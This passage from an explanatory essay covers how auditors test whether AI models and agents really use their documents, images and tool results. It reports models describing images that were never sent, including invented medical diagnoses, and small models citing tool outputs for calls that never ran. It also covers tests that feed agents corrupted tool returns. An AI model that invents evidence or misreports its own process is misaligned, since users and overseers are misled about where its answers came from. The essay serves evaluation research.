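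They then had a model check whether each candidate stated the same fact. This raised the share of real copies among the candidates to 61 per cent and cut the amount of the page that was hidden to a third of what it had been. Hiding the candidates that passed produced 78 per cent of the extra effect of hiding all the known copies instead of just one. But the check found only 55 per cent of the pages that contained a copy.

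Removing more text also makes the input stranger, so the auditor needs matched controls like those in the previous section. If the answer then changes, it depended on the fact, but the auditor still does not know which copy the agent read. If the answer stays the same, the agent may have remembered the figure, and deleting text from the documents cannot remove that memory.

### Averaging over subsets

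Another approach is to measure how much each source adds in different combinations. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a source's average contribution over every possible order of adding the sources one at a time.

Suppose the probability of "48.2 billion" is 10 per cent with no documents, 90 per cent with only the filing, 80 per cent with only the press release and 95 per cent with both. In percentage points, the contributions are:

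| Order | Filing adds | Press release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Filing first | 90 − 10 = 80 | 95 − 90 = 5 |
| Press release first | 95 − 80 = 15 | 80 − 10 = 70 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 47.5 | 37.5 |

Leave-one-out gives the filing 15 points and the press release 5, only 20 of the 85 points that the documents add together. The Shapley values add up to all 85. The gap between the two methods' totals is largest when the contributions are completely redundant. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent 0, while the Shapley value gives each 14/3, or about 4.7.

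An exact calculation needs a result for every subset, which means 1,024 subsets for ten documents and over a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore regards it as feasible only for small numbers of documents. *TracLLM* (2025) describes estimating the values from a random sample of orders. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the tokens needed to less than 6 per cent of a full calculation by scoring how well each source supports the points in the answer, so its scores measure that support rather than whether the model used the source.

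Even exact Shapley values cannot determine which source caused an answer in a case of preemption because, as *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) points out, they measure marginal contributions and do not identify the cause of a particular event. Two identical press releases would normally share the credit even if the agent copied from only one. Documents also get less credit when the model remembers the answer. If the model gave "48.2 billion" with a probability of 90 per cent without any documents, the filing and the press release would have only 5 percentage points to share, even if the agent read both carefully.

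### Inventing a company

An auditor can rule out memory by inventing a retailer and writing its filing. The model cannot have memorized the revenue of a company that does not exist, so only the last two rows of the first truth table remain possible. If the agent reports the invented figure and stops doing so when the auditor removes it, the answer depended on the filing. Because the auditor wrote the documents, they also know where every copy of the figure is.

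The drawback of testing with invented companies is that the agent may treat famous ones differently. In the false-value experiment by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original value in 13.2 per cent of the cases where it could also give that value without any passages, and in 2.9 per cent of those where it could not. Invented companies would resemble the second group, so a test using only them could seriously underestimate how often an agent answers from memory about companies it knows.

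Obscure real companies are a compromise, since models have memorized less about them. The auditor can first ask for the revenue without the filing and discard any company whose revenue the model gives correctly. This screening is imperfect. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original value in 35 answers, and in six of those cases it had failed to give that value without passages. The passages may have helped it recall the value, or the automatic labels may have been wrong.

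### What a contradicting figure proves

Unlike deletion, replacement can distinguish the reading-first agent from the recall-first agent. It keeps the real company but makes the filing disagree with the agent's memory. If the auditor changes 48.2 billion to 51.7 billion throughout the filing, the reading-first agent answers "51.7 billion" and the recall-first agent answers "48.2 billion".

An agent might recall a figure, check it against the filing and switch only if the two disagree. If a test changes the filing's figure from 48.2 billion to 51.7 billion, this agent will answer "51.7 billion", even though in the original run it recalled 48.2 billion and kept it because the filing agreed. The test proves that the agent can use the filing and that its answer depends on the figure there, but not that the filing produced the original answer.

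Models sometimes detect a conflict between a document and their memory. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B gave both the false value from the passages and the value from its memory, and flagged that the source seemed wrong, in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total. The other five models did this in less than 1 per cent of cases. A contradiction can therefore prompt a comparison that might not have happened, or might not have mattered, when the document and memory agreed.

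The opposite mistake is also possible, because an agent may read the filing and reject an implausible figure. When Abbas and colleagues altered dates, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original more often as the changes grew larger, in 4.6 per cent of cases for changes of 2 to 5 years, 8.2 per cent for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3 per cent for 120 to 200 years. An auditor who changed 48.2 billion to 482 billion might therefore conclude that an agent had not read the filing when it had read the figure and reasonably doubted it.

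For many purposes, it is enough to know that an agent would follow the filing if the figure in it changed. When the filing and the agent's memory agree on a figure, it is harder to tell which one the agent used. Abbas and colleagues measured how confident six models were in the disputed value with the original passages present. For five of them, confidence did no better than chance at separating answers that followed the passages from answers that came from memory.

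### Compensation inside the network

Researchers run into a similar problem when they remove parts of a model instead of parts of its input. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each adding to a running total. The model uses this total to compute a raw score, or logit, for every possible next word. Removing one layer can cause later layers to change what they add.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that later layers of a model can compensate when an earlier layer's output is replaced. They had a 7-billion-parameter model complete factual statements, such as the name of the sport Honus Wagner played. They then replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with its output on unrelated prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer. Other late layers, which normally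 lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads (units within attention layers) are largely responsible for this prediction, but removing them changed Mary's lead over John, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each one separately and adding up the effects.

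Removing a completely dormant backup from an intact model has no effect, just like removing an irrelevant part. Gong and colleagues therefore removed each candidate head with and without the three main heads present, and looked for heads whose removal had a larger effect when the main heads were absent. This test is close to Halpern and Pearl's idea of testing one cause while holding others at chosen values. The test identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

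Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such backups are dormant. They gradually weakened and reversed a signal that four models used to judge statements true or false. Of the 81 downstream components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a dormant backup should do nothing at first and then respond suddenly. 52 of those 68 worked against the signal. On this account, such components always oppose the signal, and removing the signal also removes their opposition. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 case behaved this way.

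*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that parts of an intact model oppose each other. It found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's contributions in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern cannot explain its backup heads. But the effect of removing a component can greatly understate its role in the intact model, whether other parts switch on to compensate or merely stop opposing it.

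The amount of compensation also varies between models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six models trained on the same data, using the same kind of name-completion task. The researchers removed enough heads to take away 0.5 points of direct support for the right name. The smallest model (410 million parameters) compensated for the whole loss, while the largest (12 billion) still had a loss of about 0.38 points. The same removal test can therefore make a component look unimportant in a small model and important in a large one, even when it contributed equally to both.

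## Withholding the image from multimodal models

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text. Testers can withhold all the visual evidence by sending the question without the image. This avoids the black patches that distort erasure tests on pictures, and it removes every copy of the evidence in the image. But the question still refers to a picture, so testers have to consider how the model responds when that picture is missing.

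*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, tested how models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic respond when images are withheld. The models often described images that nobody had sent instead of saying that they were missing. They also kept much of their accuracy on image benchmarks without the images.

### Describing images that do not exist

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, number plates and satellite photographs. They sent each question without an image and without mentioning that one was missing. If a question could make sense on its own, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

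They call it the mirage effect when a model describes a non-existent image without expressing any doubt. To measure it, they asked GPT-5 whether each response mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty, and calculated

mirage rate = 100% − share of responses that did either.

The models had an average mirage rate of over 60 per cent. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Each listed structures that supported its answer. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini-3-Pro counted ninety-eight people.

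GPT-5's instructions as judge were looser than the definition. GPT-5 was not asked to check whether the response described an image, so a one-word answer would count as a mirage, and a refusal to give medical advice would too if it didn't mention the missing image. A detailed invented description would not count if it expressed some uncertainty. The published examples show that the behaviour is real, but the exact rate depends on how GPT-5 judged such cases.

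The rate also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models. The models detected missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interface that developers use, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of this difference. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the phrase disables a safeguard in the apps. The phrase also falsely implies that there is an image, which alone may explain the change.

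They used a similar phrase when they asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered normal results and refusals. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis" of "my" scan or skin mole. People usually ask for a diagnosis when they suspect a problem, so the wording may have contributed to the bias toward disease.

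An image can easily go missing in ordinary use. Suppose the retailer's annual filing is a scan and the upload fails. A model that has memorized the revenue could still answer "48.2 billion" and describe the table where it supposedly found the figure. Asadi and colleagues suggest that systems guard against this by comparing each answer with the one the model gives without the image.

### OpenAI's missing-image test

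OpenAI reported its own version of this test in the 2025 system card for GPT-5, a safety report published with the model. The company removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. A classifier then judged 87 per cent of responses deceptive for an older model, o3, and 9 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning turned on.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed, including questions about unavailable images, and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. The low figure shows that this training worked on a closely related test. The training may not have carried over fully to other prompts, because GPT-5 was also one of the models included in the high Phantom-0 average. But the two tests used different questions and judges, so their rates are not directly comparable.

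The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these rates for two later models:

| Model | Strict output format (%) | Lenient output format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8 | 54.0 |

Some prompts contained instructions such as "Only output an integer", which don't allow the model to say that the image is missing. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 prioritized such instructions over declining to answer. This accounts for part of the increase, as OpenAI says, but GPT-5.2 also did much worse than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient.

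OpenAI has since measured deception in other ways. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimate how often it occurs on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that the tool was unavailable about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This is encouraging for missing evidence in general, but a model that reports a missing search tool can still fail to report a missing image. The figures for GPT-5.2 date from December 2025, so they are a poor guide to how current models treat missing images.

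Anthropic runs a related category of tests for "input hallucinations", which include inventing content when an input is missing, according to hugobowne's summary of its Claude Mythos Preview results in *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

### Benchmark accuracy without images

A model that invents an image may still give the right answer. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three covered medicine and biology: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions). The others were MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, and two sets of questions about videos.

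The prompts were identical in both conditions. Most required the model to select exactly one answer, which discouraged it from pointing out that the image was missing. This is reasonable for measuring how much the text reveals about the answer, but it makes answering without the image weak evidence that the model tends to invent images.

Asadi and colleagues define

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%.

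The models' average scores were between 70 and 80 per cent. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with the medical ones towards the top. A medical question may describe the patient's age and symptoms in enough detail to suggest a diagnosis, and some diseases are much more common than others. The models may also have seen the benchmarks in training. Without images, Gemini-3-Pro scored higher when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned some of the patterns linking that benchmark's questions to their answers.

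They then trained a partial-input baseline on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The baseline was Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 100,000 of the questions without the images. On a private test set, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10 per cent. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test before this training.

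The radiologists had the X-rays, but only the small model had trained on 100,000 practice questions with the same quirks as the benchmark. It had learned to predict the benchmark's answers from their wording, which is useless for reading a new X-ray. A model can therefore score high on ReXVQA without an image, but this result does not show that the frontier models got their scores that way.

### Correcting the mirage score for guessing

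Correct guesses raise the mirage score, which is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. Suppose a model gets 75 per cent of yes-or-no questions right with images and guesses at random without them. It will get about 50 per cent right by guessing, so its mirage score will be about 50 / 75 = 67 per cent, even though it can't answer any of the questions from the text alone.

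This affects one of the study's most striking claims, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy gained by adding them. This is equivalent to a mirage score above 50 per cent. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as VQA-RAD, guessing at random without the images gives a mirage score of at least 50 per cent, however well the model uses images when it has them.

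The usual remedy is to subtract the accuracy expected from random guessing, 1/*n* for questions with *n* options, from both scores:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − 1/*n*) / (accuracy with images − 1/*n*).

The corrected score assumes that a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random among the *n* options for the rest, so its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. Solving for *k* gives *k* = (accuracy − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*). The corrected score is the value of *k* without images divided by its value with images.

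Asadi and colleagues do not make this correction, but they published enough figures for three of the models to calculate it. GPT-5.1 got 456 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions right without images, which is 43.8 per cent. It scored 61.5 per cent with images, so its mirage score is 43.8 / 61.5, or 71 per cent. Each question has five options, so the corrected score is (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20), or 57 per cent. The same calculation for the other published counts gives:

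| Benchmark and model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Mirage score (%) | Corrected score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
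| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

MMMU-Pro questions have four options here, so chance is 25 per cent. The correction lowers the average of these nine scores from 63 to 47 per cent. The models therefore kept much of their accuracy without images, but less than the headline figures suggest.

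Two of Gemini-3-Pro's uncorrected scores are below 50 per cent, which contradicts the claim about every model and benchmark. The counts come from the part of the study that filters benchmarks, so they may belong to different runs from the headline results.

Gemini-3-Pro's low scores could mean that it depended more on the images, or that it more often detected that the image was missing and declined to answer, which counts as a wrong answer. The correction assumes that a model always picks an option, so it would understate how well a model that sometimes declines can answer from the text. Reporting refusals separately would distinguish between these explanations.

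OpenAI's models also ran at "high" reasoning effort with images but "medium" without them, because the higher setting sometimes led to endless output when the image was missing. If more effort improves accuracy, the medium setting lowered the mirage scores slightly. Asadi and colleagues found no significant difference between the settings on the datasets they checked.

### Removing the image silently or saying so

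To find questions that do not need an image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare this method with removing the image without telling the model. When they announced the removal, they added "However, the image has been removed for this question" to the prompt, then asked for a best guess and a written reason.

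Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt announced that the image was missing than when the image was removed silently. In MMMU-Pro, silent removal gave a higher score in 23 of the 30 subjects, a lower score in five, and the same score in two. So a designer who uses only the guess instruction will probably underestimate how many questions a model can answer from text alone.

Asadi and colleagues explain this by proposing that the model works in two ways. When it is told that the image is missing, it answers cautiously from obvious clues in the question. When nobody mentions the missing image, it behaves as if it had one, and describing a plausible picture brings in associations that it would not otherwise use. For example, a question might mention a lifelong smoker with a lung tumour and ask which feature is visible under the microscope. A model that starts by describing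 a typical slide from such a patient may arrive at the right option, while a model told to guess might choose the option that sounds most common.

This is plausible but unproven, and Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the mechanism. They also changed several things at once. They told the model that the image was missing, described the task as guessing, asked for a reason, and left in an earlier instruction to answer from the image, which contradicted the announcement. Any of these could have lowered accuracy. A tester could separate their effects by announcing the removal without asking for a guess, and by asking for a reason in both conditions.

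Silent removal is closer to a failed upload and seems better at revealing clues in the text. Announced removal is better for checking what a model can do when told it has no image. A score from only one of these tests may understate how much can be answered from the text, since training a model on the text alone may reveal more, as it did for ReXVQA.

### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues proposed a way to repair existing benchmarks, which they call B-Clean:

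1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the deleted questions, and delete whatever it answers correctly too.
4. Run the models on the remaining questions with images.

They applied it to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, leaving out the optional step. About three quarters of the questions disappeared. The accuracies with images before and after filtering were:

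| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 (%) | Gemini-2.5-Pro (%) | Gemini-3-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the right-hand figures as absolute measures, so the figures don't show exactly how much of the models' accuracy comes from the images and how much from the text. The reason is how the filter chooses questions.

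Removing every question that at least one of three models answers correctly without the image also removes many questions that were answered by luck. If the models guess independently among five options, the chance that all three miss a question is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, so guessing alone would remove about 49 per cent of the benchmark. With four options, it would remove about 58 per cent. A question removed because of a lucky guess may need its image just as much as one that remains.

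The published counts suggest that luck or differences between the models played a large part on MicroVQA. If each model's correct answers without images had been independent of the others', about 219 questions would have survived, close to the actual 240. The correct answers would have overlapped more if all three models had relied on the same clues in the text. On MMMU-Pro, about 250 questions would have survived under independence, but 428 did, so the models tended to succeed on the same questions.

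The filter also biases the models' scores downward, because it keeps only questions that a model got wrong without the image. A model that ignores images and always gives the same answer to the same question would score zero after filtering. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent on MicroVQA, below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing, which suggests that some of its wrong answers probably stayed the same when it received the image. This is only modest evidence by itself, since a random guesser would score this low on 240 questions about one time in twenty.

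The surviving questions also seem unusually hard in ways that have little to do with text clues. Before filtering, GPT-5.1 got about 641 MicroVQA questions right with images, and only about 37 of these survived. The filter deleted 802 questions, 456 because GPT-5.1 had answered them correctly without images and the other 346 because one of the Gemini models had. Even if GPT-5.1 got all 456 right with images, it must also have got at least 641 − 37 − 456 = 148 of the other 346 right.

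GPT-5.1 had therefore failed two groups of questions without images. With images, it scored at least 43 per cent on one group and 15 per cent on the other, assuming that the scores before and after filtering come from the same run. The groups differ only in whether a Gemini model had succeeded without the image. A question with an error in its answer key, for instance, is likely to survive the filter because models rarely give the "correct" answer to it. The filter also removed at least 148 cases that GPT-5.1 answered wrongly without the image and correctly with it, which are the cases that someone looking for image use would most want to keep.

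Asadi and colleagues also point out that the models' rankings changed after filtering on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on both, but they ended up only about two points apart on MedXpertQA-MM (roughly ten questions) and one point apart on MMMU-Pro (roughly five questions), so the new order could easily be due to chance.

The results for MMMU-Pro are better evidence that the models used the images. All three had failed these 428 questions without images, but answered 67 to 73 per cent correctly with images. Some of the improvement may come from random variation between runs, but guessing would give only about 25 per cent correct answers. A tester could measure that variation by running the same questions again without images.

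### When the model has the image

Some reactions to *Mirage* treated its results as evidence about how models use images. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took the chest X-ray result as a sign that "something is deeply wrong". *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026) disputes the popular reading that models bypass images completely and blames benchmarks that let a model reach the right answer from text alone.

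The second view fits the evidence better. The model that scored highest on chest X-rays could not accept images, and the multimodal models' scores without images show only that they could ignore the images. Asadi and colleagues agree that their results do not show that models never use images.

They go too far in one passage, where they write that a system whose outputs barely change without the image is by definition not basing its reasoning on the image. The question and the image can contain the same information, so a system that uses the image when it is available could still give similar outputs without it.

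*Mirage Probes* (2026) argues that there are two kinds of mirage, textual bias and spurious images. In textual bias, the model answers from patterns in language without engaging its visual processing. With a spurious image, the model builds false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it. To study them, the researchers paired wordings of a question about the same image, one that led to a mirage and one that did not. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models to distinguish the two cases.

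The classifiers succeeded at several points inside the models, while one that only counted words in the questions failed. The difference therefore goes beyond vocabulary, though this test cannot rule out subtler differences in wording. The researchers distinguished the two kinds by how the classifiers' success varied between benchmarks and by a measure of how much each model could answer from text alone. This evidence is indirect, because a classifier can detect that two internal states differ without showing that one of them contains a false image.

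If textual bias and inventing an image are separate problems, filters such as B-Clean address only the first. Removing questions with revealing text would reduce textual bias, but a model could still invent an image when the text reveals nothing, as Gemini-3-Pro did when it read out a Texas number plate from a non-existent photograph. The mirage score cannot separate the two problems, because a model that invents an image can still answer correctly if the image is based on clues in the question.

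To find out whether a model uses an image it has received, a tester has to change the image, as Lotfinia and colleagues did with X-rays. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* uses classic visual illusions, which models may have memorized. In one type, two equal lines look unequal because of the shapes around them. If a tester lengthens one line, a model that examines the picture should change its answer, while a model that recognizes the illusion and recalls the textbook explanation will still call the lines equal.

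The researchers gradually changed such pictures and also tested matched versions without the part that creates the illusion. These controls help distinguish a model that relies on memory from one that cannot detect small differences in length. The researchers found that unchanged answers had more than one cause across several model families. A model that keeps calling the lines equal may be recalling the illusion, or it may have processed the picture without detecting the change.

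## Changing what a tool returns to an agent

An agent has to fetch its evidence with tools, which gives an auditor a convenient place to intervene. Whoever controls the tool can change the retailer's filing before the agent receives it. But tools also give the agent more ways to end up without the evidence. It may answer before calling the tool, or call it and never open what comes back. Evidence can drop out at four steps:

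| What goes wrong | In the retailer's case | How an auditor can tell |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not call the tool | It answers "48.2 billion" without requesting the filing | The trace contains no call |
| It does not read the return | It searches, gets a link to the filing and answers without opening it | The trace contains a search but no opened document |
| It reads the return but does not use it | It opens a filing altered to say 51.7 billion and answers "48.2 billion" | The answer stays the same when the return changes |
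| It invents values | The filing comes back blank and it reports a figure anyway | The return contains no such figure |

Agents often answer without reading their sources in full. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) gave agents one tool that searches a set of passages and returns five short snippets, and another that opens a passage in full. With reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5-mini answered without opening any passage on 215, 261 and 617 of the 1,000 questions in each of three datasets. When the researchers rejected these answers and told the agent to read first, accuracy on those questions rose by 15 to 20 points. Giving the agent the same text directly produced less than half of that gain, perhaps because an agent that goes back to read can also choose what to look at next.

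An agent that never opened a passage may still have seen the answer in a snippet. Long returns can cause the opposite problem, because many systems cut them into chunks. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) analyses session logs in which agents never asked for the second chunk. A trace can therefore record that an agent fetched a filing even though the agent never received the page with the revenue.

Agents also carry on after reading evidence that they should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task can be completed and the other has a single change that should make the agent stop, such as contradictory records. In some tasks, the agent could discover the problem only by using its tools. When agents wrongly went ahead with these tasks, they had already seen the problem in a tool return 74 per cent of the time.

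### ToolFailBench

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, designed a test that separates these failures. It contains 750 tasks that require a tool, divided equally between finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each one runs as follows:

1. The model receives a question and a set of tools, and decides whether to call one.
2. If it makes a valid call, it receives an invented return that contradicts the value it probably remembers.
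3. It writes its answer without making further calls.

If the model's memorized figure for the retailer's revenue is 48.2 billion and the tool returns 51.7 billion, the right answer is 51.7 billion. In another 250 control tasks, the same tools are available but unnecessary, so a model that calls a tool every time will fail those tasks.

Soni tested 19 models, which the company websites and leaderboards would mostly describe as capable tool users. The best, Grok-4.3, used the tool cleanly in 86.33 per cent of the tasks that required one. Five of the models show the range of results:

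| Model | Clean use (%) | Skipped the call (%) | Ignored the return (%) | Added invented details (%) | Needless calls on controls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.33 | 19.87 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.28 | 28.53 | 5.11 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58 | 24.23 | 11.17 | 2.02 | 77.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 1.61 | 98.39 |

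Across all 19 models, skipped calls ranged from 11.80 to 28.53 per cent and ignored returns from 0.67 to 30.43 per cent. Skipping calls was more common than ignoring returns for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. An auditor who only altered returns would therefore have missed most failures, because a skipped call has no return to alter.

The rates for ignored returns are percentages of all 750 tasks, including those where the model never made a call. Llama-3.1-8B made a valid call in 79.36 per cent of tasks (100 − 20.64), so it ignored 38 per cent of the returns it received (30.43 / 79.36). Its skipped calls are puzzling because it called a tool on almost every control task. Some may have been failed attempts, since Soni counts any trace without a valid, executed call as a skip.

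Two small models that Soni left out of the ranking never executed a tool call. In several cases they still began their answers with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. A user who saw only the answer would assume the model had used the tool. One of the two, Mistral-7B, may have executed no calls partly because of the software that converts its text into tool calls.

### Who decides whether the model used the return

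Detecting a skipped tool call is easy, but deciding whether an answer used what the tool returned takes some interpretation. Soni combined three raters by majority vote. One was a set of fixed rules that marked a return as ignored if the expected value was missing from the answer. The other two were language models with different instructions.

Fixed rules give the same result every time, but they can reject a correct answer in a different format, such as "48,200 million" instead of "48.2 billion". The two model judges together overruled the rules in 8.4 per cent of cases. The average clean-use rate was 71.05 per cent under the rules alone and 75.02 per cent under the majority vote. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 68.93 to 76.47 per cent.

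Soni measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.77 between the two judges and about 0.65 between the rules and each judge. Soni acknowledges that the judges could share blind spots, so their agreement does not prove that they were right. For ignored returns, kappa among the three raters was only 0.53, partly because the label is rare. A difference of about eight tasks, such as 0.67 against 1.74 per cent, is weak evidence that two models differ.

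Labelling may also affect a result that matters for the retailer's agent. With labels from the rules alone and the two Llama models excluded, the median model ignored 12.24 per cent of tool returns in finance and 0.68 per cent in cybersecurity. Soni plausibly suggests that remembered share prices and market values compete with what the tool returns. But the raters also agreed least on finance, so differences in how models write figures could explain part of the gap.

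### Agents that adopt corrupted returns

ToolFailBench rewards a model for repeating a false value. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, published two months later, count the same behaviour as a failure. They gave 14 models three tools and corrupted what came back:

- In web search, they rewrote the results to support a wrong answer, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor.
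- For summaries, a second language model reported on a document, and they replaced one of its main claims with a false one.
- In arithmetic, a program calculated the answer, and they changed the size of every number it printed by up to a factor of two, sometimes reversing the sign as well.

The adoption rate is how often the corrupted content reached the agent's final answer. It is a weak measure of poor judgement on its own, because people give agents tools to supply information the model lacks. Yang and colleagues therefore also report an override rate, which is the adoption rate on items the model usually gets right without the tool.

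| Tool | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Running code | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The override rate is stronger evidence of misplaced trust, but some overrides are reasonable. If search results name a different chancellor from the one a model learned in training, the model's information may be out of date. That reason doesn't apply to settled facts. Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving corrupted results. On questions whose answers never change, the override rate for search was still above one half.

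Some agents noticed the problem and still adopted the false value. Two Qwen models whose full reasoning was available mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 per cent of the arithmetic runs where they adopted a corrupted result, and in most of those runs they also wrote down the correct value. But across search and arithmetic, agents warned the user in only 4.2 per cent of answers that contained corrupted content. A sceptical remark in the trace is therefore poor evidence that the agent rejected what the tool returned.

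How a model receives a value also affects whether the model adopts it. Six models adopted 40.2 per cent of corrupted arithmetic results when a tool returned them, but only 1.8 per cent when the user supplied the same output. The models' access to tools also differed between the two conditions, so the source of the output may not explain the whole gap. Still, an auditor who pastes an altered filing into a prompt may get a very different result from one who alters it inside the agent's own tool.

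### Separating use from deference

The two designs grade the same answer in opposite ways. Soni treats the tool as the authority and tests whether the answer depends on it, while Yang and colleagues treat the tool as wrong and test whether the agent resists it. A model that copies every return would get full marks on Soni's 750 tasks but the worst possible adoption rate on Yang and colleagues' test, and a model that always answers from memory would get the opposite results.

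Neither score can identify an agent that weighs its evidence. Suppose the retailer's true revenue is 48.2 billion and three agents all remember it correctly. The first ignores returns, the second copies them, and the third follows them unless it has a reason for doubt:

| What the tool returns | Ignores returns | Copies returns | Weighs returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.2 billion | 48.2 billion | 48.2 billion | 48.2 billion |
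| 51.7 billion, with no sign of an error | 48.2 billion | 51.7 billion | 51.7 billion |
| 51.7 billion, in a record marked "test data" | 48.2 billion | 51.7 billion | Checks another source or reports the doubt |

The second row is an ordinary replacement test of whether the agent uses what the tool returns. The third row tests for deference, meaning that the agent follows the return even when it has good reason not to. An auditor needs to run both tests and decide beforehand what the agent should do in each.

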